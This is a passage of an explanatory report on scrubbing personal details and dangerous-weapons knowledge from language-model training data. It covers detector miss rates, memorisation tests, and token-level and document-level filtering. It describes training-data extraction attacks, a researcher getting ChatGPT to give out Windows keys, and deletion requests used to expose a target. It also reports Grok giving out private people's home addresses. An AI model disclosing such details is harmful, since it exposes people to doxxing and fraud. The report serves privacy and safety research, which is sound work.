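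*Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, masks the details in documents with up to five matches and removes documents with six or more. Its makers reasoned that pages with that many matches probably expose other personal details too. The 2023 audit of C4 supports this. Of the 100 documents with the most matches, eight were voter records and 31 were lists of mobile numbers with their owners' full names, which would all remain if only the numbers were masked.

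Dolma's makers report masking only 0.02% of their web documents, which seems too low. Subramani and colleagues found about nine million email addresses in C4, which is drawn from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. If only 0.02% of C4's documents contained those addresses, each would have more than 120 on average, yet almost all documents with personal details had six or fewer. Either Dolma's detectors missed many personal details or the published percentage is wrong.

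### Copies and misses

Suppose Ellery's number appears ten times in the corpus and the detector finds 99% of telephone numbers. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector catches all ten copies is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so at least one copy survives about 9.6% of the time. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one survives is 63%.

Copies of a telephone number tend to share a format, so a detector that misses one copy will often miss the others too. Suppose a corpus contains ten copies of each of 1,000 people's numbers. A detector that misses 1% of copies at random leaves about 100 copies spread over about 96 people, almost all of whom have only one copy left. A detector that misses only a format used by 1% of people also leaves 100 copies, but they are all ten copies of ten people's numbers. Both detectors remove 99% of the copies, but those ten people are probably in more danger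 than the 96, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

In practice, anonymisation can miss personal details written in unusual formats. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines the anonymisation of search data that Google has to share with competitors under EU law. The process failed to remove telephone numbers that people had typed in unusual groups of digits. It also left in thousands of Gmail addresses, hundreds of them written as a name, some digits and "at gmail.com".

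Removing duplicates reduces the harm from a missed number, but the usual method compares whole documents. StarCoder's team broke each file into short overlapping sequences and treated two files as duplicates if they had about 70% of their sequences in common. That would remove mirror copies of Ellery's page but leave her number in three business directories that list her among different neighbours, because those pages have little text in common. If she has asked for removal, the developer can search for her digits, ignoring spaces and punctuation, but this doesn't protect people who haven't asked.

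The same password or key can appear many times in web data. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive, by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials. The company found 11,908 passwords and keys that still worked, on 2.76 million web pages, or roughly one page in a thousand. Of these, 63% were on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, the company scanned the public archive and not DeepSeek's finished corpus, so a developer's filters might have removed some of the credentials before training. But the count excludes credentials that had stopped working, which a model can memorise just as easily.

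Removing some people's details can also put others at risk. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on text containing email addresses, removed the addresses that the model leaked, and trained it again. The new model leaked some different addresses, which the first had nearly memorised. It took four rounds before the same 25,000 prompts produced no more leaks. A developer who removes only the details that people complain about may therefore have to repeat the removal and retraining.

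### Checking a sample

The easiest way to audit a filter is to read a sample of what it flagged, but this measures only false matches. To count the misses, someone has to read text that the filter did not flag, most of which contains no personal details. Subramani and Luccioni's team could not measure misses in C4 because nobody had labelled all the personal details in it. The team did the checking itself, since hiring outside workers would have exposed people's details to more strangers. Human labellers also miss details. When StarCoder's team inspected 300 of its labelled files, it found that the workers had marked 99% of the email addresses but only 53% of the identity codes, and it dropped that category.

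A small sample can't rule out a low miss rate. A filter that misses 1% of telephone numbers still has about a 5% chance of catching every one in a sample of 300. Going by the 2023 figures, Presidio found nearly 19 million real telephone numbers in C4, and 1% of that is almost 190,000.

An easier test is to plant invented details in the text and count how many the filter misses. The test can miss failures if the details appear in too few formats. *CyberCane* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent email, removes personal details before sending messages to an outside language model. Its redactor caught every date in three formats but none that put the day first, so a test using only those three formats would have found no errors.

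### What developers document

Published practice varies widely, even for telephone numbers. In the table, "no" means the source doesn't list the category, so a team may have done more than it reported. The row for OpenAI describes the released Privacy Filter. GlotCC uses code from DataTrove, the toolkit behind the FineWeb web corpus. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, uses Presidio and patterns.

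| Source | Telephone numbers | Card or bank numbers | Names | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | private ones | yes | private ones | a marker replaces it |
| *Apertus* | no | IBANs only | no | a marker replaces it |
| *Dolma* | yes | no | no | a marker replaces it, or the document goes |
| *GlotCC* | no | no | no | an example address replaces an email address |
| *The German Commons* | yes | yes | no | a generic value replaces it |
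| *StarCoder* | no | no | yes | a marker replaces it |

Borkar and colleagues also cite Google's Gemma 2 as a model whose developer filtered personal information out of its training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reuses the earlier StarCoder recogniser, but removes only email addresses from scientific papers taken from one large archive. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the removal step for text. It also adds images and audio, for which it relies mostly on filtering by the datasets' publishers, so a telephone number on a photographed shop sign could get into the corpus.

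None of these sources lists gift-card codes among the things it removes. The closest is a test example in the Privacy Filter model card, in which a customer's gift-card number is described as "a dice-roll sequence". OpenAI counts it as an account number, so the filter may well catch some gift-card codes, but the company gives no separate figure for them. In the test that includes this example, which uses similarly misleading descriptions, the filter found 69% of the details.

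A retailer could make the job much easier, because it has a list of its own codes. Instead of the codes themselves, it could send the developer a hash of each one, which is easy to calculate from the code but can be reversed only by guessing. The developer would hash every string of the right length in the corpus and delete the matches. Sending hashes is safe for long random codes but not for telephone numbers, since anyone with a list of hashed numbers could hash all one million Harnley numbers in a moment and see which ones were on it.

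The company that issued a key or code can also cancel it, which makes it useless even if a model has memorised it. Truffle Security could not contact thousands of website owners, so it helped the companies that had issued the most affected keys to revoke or replace several thousand of them. A retailer could do the same with a leaked gift-card code, but Ellery would have to change her telephone number.

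## Checking whether removed identifiers still come out

A filter will miss some telephone numbers and the model may memorise some of those, so the developer also needs to test the trained model. Counting the working numbers in its answers isn't enough, because leaving a number out of training only prevents the model from memorising it. A chatbot may also make up digits that happen to belong to someone, or find a working number with a search tool.

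### Planted numbers and comparison models

A developer can tell memory from luck by planting numbers of its own. Suppose it makes up 400 Harnley numbers at random and puts 200 of them on invented business pages in the raw corpus, before the filter runs. After training, it ranks each of the 400 among the million possible Harnley numbers, by the probability that the model gives them. Researchers convert the rank into bits and call the result exposure:

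exposure = log₂(possible numbers) − log₂(rank)

A number in first place has an exposure of about 20 bits, a number in 1,000th place about 10 bits, and a number in the middle of the list 1 bit. Only one number in a thousand would land in the top 1,000 by chance, so almost all of the 200 numbers the developer held back should score below 10 bits. If the planted numbers score no higher than that, the model hasn't memorised them. The filter may have caught them, or the model may not memorise numbers it sees so rarely. To find out which, the developer can plant another batch after the filter has run and see whether those score higher.

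Held-back numbers don't help with a fact that a model can infer, such as Ellery's home town. For such a fact, the developer must instead compare the model with one trained without the pages that name the town. If the original model gives the correct town a probability of 0.8 and the comparison model gives it 0.5, most of the original model's probability comes from inference.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 small models, each on a random half of the images, so about half the models had trained on any given image. The gap between those models' scores on the image and the other models' scores showed how much difference training on it had made. Each model took 16 seconds to train on one graphics chip, whereas a large language model may be too expensive to train even twice. A check that needs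 less computing is possible when the text enters during fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues first ran their prompts on the models before fine-tuning, to make sure that the models didn't already produce the email addresses that fine-tuning would add.

### Counting what comes out

Users of a hosted model often can't see its probabilities, so most studies count the identifiers that appear in its answers. That count depends on how much the tester already knows. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) defines three attacks. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever details appear. In reconstruction, the attacker knows the surrounding text, such as Ellery's name and trade, and tries to fill in the digits. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates and uses the model to find the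 most likely one. Someone who has narrowed Ellery's number down to eight possibilities needs only 3 more bits from the model, compared with 20 for someone starting from the area code. The model may therefore reveal her number to someone with a short list even if it never prints it.

The tester also has to check each match against the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021, with 5,000 prompts that named nobody. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence in the model's training data. The paper counts only verified addresses, because a model will almost always write something that looks like an address if the text calls for one. Even a verified address may be a guess, since many companies build addresses from a first name and a surname, and a model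 could put together a real employee's address without having seen it.

A test that finds no leaks only puts an upper limit on the leak rate. If 25,000 prompts produce no leak, the true rate is probably below 3 in 25,000, or 0.012% (with 95% confidence). A service that handles ten million similar prompts a day could still have up to 1,200 leaks a day. The limit also doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, such as those from an attacker who knows the text around a removed identifier.

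### From GPT-2 to deployed chatbots

The East Stroudsburg example, in which GPT-2 produced a real person's contact details, comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). The researchers found 46 memorised passages with people's names and 32 with contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One memorised random identifier appeared in only one training document, though a document can repeat a string many times. GPT-2 had also memorised text that had since disappeared from the web, so taking down a page doesn't remove its text from models already trained on it.

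The Register's *What happens when your massive text-generating neural net starts spitting* (2021) gives preliminary figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 from Ariel Herbert-Voss, one of the researchers. When prompted directly, the models produced something that looked like personal information about 20% of the time, and the digits were valid about 10% of the time. Attempts to get a particular person's number succeeded about 1% of the time. The 10% figure is weak evidence of memorization, since random digits would do as well if a tenth of the possible numbers were in use. The 1% figure is much stronger evidence, because even with the right area code, a random guess has about a one in 8 million chance of matching a particular person's US number. Nearly all of those successes must therefore have come from memorization.

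A model can also attach a memorised number to the wrong owner. Hilary Mason, a technology entrepreneur, had GPT-2 write a crime story that ended with a telephone number, supposedly for an Oregon police department. The number was real but belonged to a community centre. Mason thought the model had memorised it, perhaps because it appeared near "Oregon" and "contact" on some web page. When she had the model write Boston numbers, most weren't active.

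In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extended this work to deployed chatbots and extracted large amounts of training text from ChatGPT, even though post-training had taught it to answer as an assistant. According to Borkar and colleagues, the same study showed that an attacker may be able to extract personal details seen in pretraining by fine-tuning a model on specially constructed data.

The evidence on newer models is uneven. The *Apertus* team found no sign that its models had memorised planted book passages, but telephone numbers are much shorter, so the finding may not apply to them. Google and Meta have published memorisation audits of their Gemini, Gemma and Llama models, though Borkar and colleagues point out that such audits typically examine only the final model. Outside tests are also harder to interpret now that chatbots can search the web. A correct telephone number from GPT-2 had to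 come from its weights or from luck, but a current chatbot may have looked it up.

### Leakage after scrubbing

Lukas and colleagues also compared defences, using text from European Court of Human Rights cases. They trained one model on the original text and another on scrubbed text, in which a detector had found and masked personal details. They trained a third with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result, and a fourth with both differential privacy and scrubbing.

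Differential privacy guarantees that, apart from a small extra term, adding one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, where the developer chooses ε. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which gives a factor of about 2,981. If a model trained without Ellery's record had a one in a million chance of producing her number, adding the record could raise that chance to 0.3% at most. But if ten records contain her number, the factor becomes *e*⁸⁰, which is too large to offer any protection in practice. Lukas and colleagues still extracted personal information from models trained with differential privacy, with about twice the precision of earlier attacks.

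Scrubbing, by contrast, fully protects the details that the detector catches and does nothing for the rest. Suppose a corpus contains a million telephone numbers, and a model trained on all of them would leak 1%, or 10,000. If the detector misses 1% of the numbers, 10,000 remain in the corpus, and at the same rate the model would leak about 100 of them. The real figure could be higher, because the missed numbers are often repeated copies, which models memorise more easily.

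The test can also miss leaks if the developer searches the model's answers with the same detector that scrubbed the corpus, because the detector will overlook the same formats again. If it misses numbers spelled out as words, a model that learned them would seem to leak nothing. The developer can avoid this by searching instead for a separate list of details known to be in the raw corpus, as long as the search allows for different ways of writing them.

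### How later training brings out earlier details

A model can pass a leakage test and later start to leak after further training, even if that training contains no new copy of the leaked detail. Borkar and colleagues found this by fine-tuning GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text with email addresses from the Enron archive inserted once each. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 short prompts drawn at random from web text. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the model's answers and the training data.

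Some addresses came out as soon as the model trained on them (immediate memorisation), and some of these later stopped coming out. Others didn't come out at first but did after the model trained on different text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. It made up as much as a third of the memorisation in their settings, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorisation. They saw similar trends in two newer open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

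The delay might have been unrelated to the later text. To check, the team took four of these addresses, went back to the point where the model had first trained on each one, and repeated the training with different data, seven times per address. The addresses came out in only about 36% of the trials on average, so the choice of later text did matter. An address for someone called John McCarthy, for example, might come out after the model has trained on addresses of other people called John. When the team removed every sequence in the later text that overlapped with the names in the affected addresses, all but 10 of the 177 addresses that had come out through assisted memorisation stopped doing so.

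Some of these addresses may have been guesses, since a model that has seen many addresses gets better at combining names. To rule this out, a tester could train another copy of the model on the later text but never on the address in question. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses, and the effect may be weaker for telephone numbers, because one person's random digits have little in common with another's.

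If a developer's filter is imperfect, a clean test result after pretraining is only provisional, because fine-tuning on harmless customer records could still bring out an address that the filter missed. The developer should repeat the test after each training stage and search for details from the whole training history, not just the latest data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model further after the developer's last test.

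### Adding and removing other people's details

How much leaks about one person also depends on who else is in the data. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on a set of email addresses, the first on 10% of them, the next on 20%, and so on up to 100%. When the models chose each token at random from the 40 most likely, the one trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 and the one trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. As the team added other people's addresses, the number extracted from an earlier set rose in 41 of 45 comparisons, by up to about 7.5 times.

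This is mostly good news for filtering. If other people's addresses make yours easier to extract, removing most of them should partly protect the few the filter misses. But the protection isn't uniform, which is why Borkar and colleagues needed four rounds of removal to stop the leaks. Removing a random 10% of the addresses, instead of the ones that had leaked, also exposed new ones. Retraining can change a model slightly even if the data stay the same, so the team retrained five more copies without removing anything. These copies leaked fewer new addresses than the models retrained after removals.

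One person's details can hide another's. Suppose the training data include Ellery and two other piano tuners in Harnley, named Brandt and Coyle, and a tester's prompt leads the model to write a piano tuner's number but doesn't specify whose. The model gives Ellery's number a probability of 50%, Brandt's 30%, Coyle's 15% and everything else 5%. If the tester always takes the most likely continuation, only Ellery's number comes out, and the test finds one leak.

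The developer deletes Ellery's record and retrains. If the other probabilities grow in proportion, the probability of Brandt's number rises to 60%, and the model gives that number instead. After the developer deletes Brandt's record, the probability of Coyle's number rises to 75%. The first model had memorised all three numbers, but the test could show only one at a time. A tester who sampled 100 answers from that model would have seen Coyle's number about 15 times, and the developer could have deleted all three records together.

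Borkar and colleagues think something similar happened in their experiment, because the first model already gave unusually high probabilities to the addresses that leaked later. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, argues more generally that audits measure leakage rather than memorisation, so they find only the most exposed memorised data.

The comparison to layers comes from Carlini and colleagues, who named the privacy onion effect in their work on image classifiers. They used an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training data. When set to wrongly pick out only one in 10,000 of the images that weren't, it identified 1.5% of those that were, most of them unusual or mislabelled. For the 45,000 least exposed of the 50,000 training images, the rate was only 0.1%. The team then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained. The rate for the remaining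 images rose to 0.6%, when it should have stayed at 0.1%. The attack now identified about 270 of them instead of 45.

The team ruled out several explanations, including noise in the measurements, the smaller dataset and duplicate images. They also tested whether deleting memorised images had freed capacity to memorise others, but filling the gap with 5,000 unusual images from another dataset hardly changed the result. They suggest that an unusual image stands out less when the dataset contains similar images that are even more unusual. For one target image, deleting just 10 carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. In principle, someone could use deletion requests to expose a particular person this way.

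It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. Borkar and colleagues note that attacks that guess whether a text was in a language model's training data often fail. Their own experiment is closer to the case of a telephone number. It suggests that developers should remove details by category across the whole corpus, not just the ones a test happens to find.

### Chatbots that gave out keys, addresses and numbers

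In July 2025 Windows Central reported that a researcher had got ChatGPT to give out Windows product keys, including one that belonged to the bank Wells Fargo. Product keys are far too long to guess, so the model must have memorised them or looked them up. Memorisation seems more likely, because the keys had already circulated on social media and forums, where people repeatedly copy such things. If so, leaving the keys out of the training data could have prevented the leak. Windows keys have a fixed layout of five groups of five characters, which makes them easier for a filter to find than most gift-card codes.

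Excluding data from training would have done much less to stop Grok, xAI's chatbot, from giving out home addresses. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes a test with the names of 33 private individuals. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of them and out-of-date ones for seven, and it refused outright only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers and relatives' names. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, notes that in screenshots of the answers, Grok credited some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal details. This suggests that Grok was searching the web, so xAI would need to restrict what the search tool returns or train the model to refuse.

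ChatGPT gave Novak an old telephone number and his former home address. Both were in the same public PDF, so the number probably also came from a search. When he asked for another number, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area.

The source is harder to establish when a chatbot gives out the wrong person's phone number. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who started to get customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the case comes from an article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, which also covered University of Washington research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

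Gemini and ChatGPT gave out a Spanish engineer's phone number as that of various businesses. Radar Digital reports that an ordinary web search for the number finds nothing, so the chatbots are less likely to have found it by searching the web, though their search tools may reach other pages. The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. If he is right, the models may have memorised it from old business pages. A filter that removes only private people's numbers would then probably have kept it, because those pages listed it as a business number.

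Google and OpenAI could narrow down the explanation by searching their training data for the digits, a check The Register recommended in 2021. If the number isn't there in any format, the models can't have memorised it. If it appears next to the name of a pharmacy or a bicycle shop, memorisation becomes the much more likely explanation.

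## Removing a field of dangerous knowledge from the corpus

A program can find telephone numbers by their format, but it can't find weapons biology that way. The relevant facts are spread across research papers, textbooks, news stories and forum answers, most of them written for harmless purposes. To leave the field out, a developer has to judge the subject of hundreds of millions of documents. Many of those judgements will be wrong, so the developer also has to decide whether it would rather remove harmless documents or keep dangerous ones.

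Not every developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out duplicates, sexual content and personal details before pretraining, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Researchers who do try often measure the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

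### A blocklist followed by a classifier

EleutherAI used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract terms from 15,231 of the biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge. Llama listed the scientific terms in each paper that rarely appear in ordinary text, then classified each term, on its own, as related to biological risk or not. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the unwanted papers rather than in general biology papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

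A program searched for these terms in all 410 million documents of the main pretraining corpus. About 92% passed and stayed in without further checks. In one approach, the team deleted every document that contained two or more terms. In the other, a classifier reviewed those documents first.

The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on labelled documents. Nearly all the papers from WMDP are scientific articles, and a classifier trained only on articles might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam question, so the team had another model rewrite papers in those forms and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and the team removed the whole document if any piece scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is low enough to remove documents that the classifier rates as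 very probably harmless.

EleutherAI's "strong" filter uses only the blocklist. It removed 8.4% of the documents in main pretraining and 9.4% in the final phase, which contains more science. The "weak" filter treats main pretraining the same way, but in the final phase the classifier reviews the documents the blocklist has flagged, and the filter removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. To keep the share of science similar, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

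The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One run took about five days on 128 graphics chips. The most thorough version of the pipeline, which used the classifier in both phases, added 0.83% to the computation. About half of this extra computation went into generating the rewritten papers, which a developer could reuse for its next model.

The table shows the scores before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge. The second row leaves out questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. For the third row, the tester gives the model the question without the four options, measures the probability the model assigns to each one as an answer, and takes the most probable.

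| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden but better than chance when they could compare the options, so they had kept either some of the knowledge or some skill at ruling out bad answers. The two filters gave similar results, even though the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents in the final phase. EleutherAI also trained a model with the classifier in both phases, which keeps more harmless text, and this model scored 25.7% with the options hidden. The model therefore seems to learn little of what WMDP tests from most of the extra documents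 that the blocklist removes.

### Most of what a filter removes is harmless

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 400,000, or one in a thousand, are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Filtering with it removes 380,000 harmful documents and misses 20,000. It also removes about 4 million harmless ones, so under 9% of the nearly 4.4 million discarded documents are harmful. For half of the discarded documents to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a thousand.

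A classifier for weapons biology makes most of its mistakes on other biology. If it wrongly removes 4 million documents from a corpus of 400 million, and all of them come from the 10 million about biology and medicine, the model loses 40% of that material. Losing 4 million random documents would hardly matter, since the developer could replace them.

A second classifier that reviews only the flagged documents helps with this. If it also detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the pipeline removes 361,000 harmful and about 200,000 harmless documents. Harmful documents then make up 64% of those removed, but the pipeline misses 39,000 of them instead of 20,000. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. A harmless paper that one wrongly flags may well be flagged by the other too.

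EleutherAI tested its blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. The blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents in both sets. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were unwanted in one set and 44% in the other. More than a third of the test documents were unwanted, a far higher share than on the web, which raises these last two percentages. But many of the harmless test documents were biology papers, which are harder to tell apart from unwanted documents than ordinary web pages are, and this lowers them. The share of the real corpus that was unwanted is unknown, but if it was one document in a hundred, at most 12% of the roughly 34 million documents that the blocklist removed from main pretraining could have been unwanted.

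EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, as OpenAI had done with the images for DALL·E 2. This is reasonable when missing a dangerous document does more damage than removing a harmless one. The difference in damage depends on how many other copies of the same knowledge the filter has missed, and on who needed the harmless text.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

A classifier can do well on a test and still make a bad filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic on removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared six ways to recognise it:

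- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules on what counts as harmful
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful CBRN text, which flags a document if the fine-tuned model predicts it much better
- the same comparison, but with harmful documents in the second model's prompt instead of fine-tuning
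- fastText, a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a search for the names of dangerous things, which measures how densely they occur.

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude write some. For harmless documents, Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP. The team scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it found with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. A perfect score is 1. Claude with written rules scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

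Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the small model and also tried adding Claude as a second step. It then trained models from scratch on the filtered corpora, drawing on a larger pool of text so that each had as many examples as the unfiltered corpus. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the score on WMDP. With Claude as the second step, the score was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. Adding the search for names made no consistent difference.

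Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than written rules do. The test was also rather easy, because the classifiers had to separate answers to weapons questions from answers to ordinary science questions, all written by Claude. In a real corpus, the useful detail may be in the methods section of a paper about something else.

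The F1 scores are also a poor guide to how a filter will perform when harmful documents are rare. Suppose that half of the test documents are harmful, and a classifier finds 96% of them, and 96% of the documents it flags are harmful. It then wrongly flags 4% of the harmless documents. In the corpus of 400 million, it would remove 384,000 harmful documents and about 16 million harmless ones. A difference of 0.02 in F1 on such a test is therefore a weak reason to prefer one filter to another.

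### How 33.7% to 30.8% becomes "33%"

With the small model as its filter, Anthropic reports a 33% reduction in accuracy on harmful questions, relative to chance. The score itself fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the team counts only the part above that:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Suppose that a model can answer some questions and guesses the rest at random from four options. A score of 33.7% then means it can answer about 11.6% of the questions, because a quarter of its guesses on the other 88.4% will be right. A score of 30.8% means it can answer about 7.7%. The filtered model can therefore answer about a third fewer questions, even though its score is only 9% lower.

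The absolute difference is small, however. Out of 100 questions, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers and the filtered one about 8. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if both scores are off by that much in opposite directions. By the same formula, EleutherAI's strong filter achieved a 46% reduction on all WMDP biology questions, and about 100% when the answer options were hidden. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the figure depends heavily on the form of the test.

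Anthropic's filter did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, or code at the chosen threshold. The results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens, a finer unit than whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered out medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the field closest to medicine.

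A concert review might contain the sentence "The tenor withdrew on Friday after surgeons found a thrombus in his femoral artery". A document filter keeps or drops the whole review, while a token filter acts only on the medical words. It can ignore the loss on those tokens, as Goldfish Loss does, so that the model reads "thrombus" but doesn't learn to predict it. This leaves the sentence intact, but the model can still learn something about "thrombus" by using it to predict the words that follow. Removal prevents this by also replacing the word with a marker, so that the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the text.

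Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This labels whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word.

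Running a model of that size over an entire corpus would be too expensive, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is disease or computers. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web documents.

Their figures also show why removing whole documents is wasteful. A document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so dropping them would lose as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave a lot of medical text behind, since 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English pages.

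To compare the methods, they trained models with 521 million weights on corpora from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, the token filter reduced performance in biology less. In the largest models, both methods lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. The token filter slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

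The results in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) are less clear. Glarou and Jaggi trained similar models and measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions, where a higher loss is worse. In models with about a billion weights, the document filter raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, and the token filter raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Both filters therefore raised the loss on biology by about a third as much as on medicine, and the ratios were similar at three smaller sizes. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because they compared filters at equal damage to medicine and Glarou and Jaggi didn't. But it suggests that whether the token filter spares more biology may depend on the classifiers and the amount removed.

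The threshold also matters when filtering tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more tokens. This takes out nearly all of the medicine but only some of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse in all subjects. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training.

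### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's best-known figure is that token removal slows the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. To get it, they measured how well their largest filtered model predicted medical text, then worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

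The filtered model is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, so computing grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, and one seven-thousandth of it corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights therefore performs like an unfiltered one with about 22 million. Document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights.

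The factor is so large partly because models improve slowly as computing grows. If ten times the computing reduces the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the loss on medical text is about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means that it is about 17% higher. An attacker would not need 7,000 times the computing to restore the knowledge, since fine-tuning on medical text takes only a small fraction of the computing used in the original training.

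The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which seems to contradict the worry that better models will work out what a filter removed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer a way to reconcile the two. In one experiment they trained models on chess games and withheld some or all of the training on how to reply to a check, an attack on the king. They then measured the odds that a model would choose a legal reply over a move that leaves the king in danger. If a developer keeps a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill, those odds change by this factor:

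(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here τ is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus, relative to how much it learns from the skill's own examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the models improved. With a perfect filter (*f* = 0), a model's odds were therefore about 13% of a fully trained model's at first and about 1.5% later. The filtered model kept improving, but the gap widened because the fully trained model improved faster.

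If the filter lets through 5% of the examples, the formula gives odds of about 17% of their full value at the earlier stage and 6% at the later one. These odds are a third higher than with a perfect filter at the earlier stage, and more than four times as high at the later one. The documents that the filter missed therefore matter more when a developer trains a better model on the same filtered corpus. The formula closely fitted chess and a larger text model's knowledge of capital cities, but it needed adjustments for other skills, so it may not hold for weapons biology.

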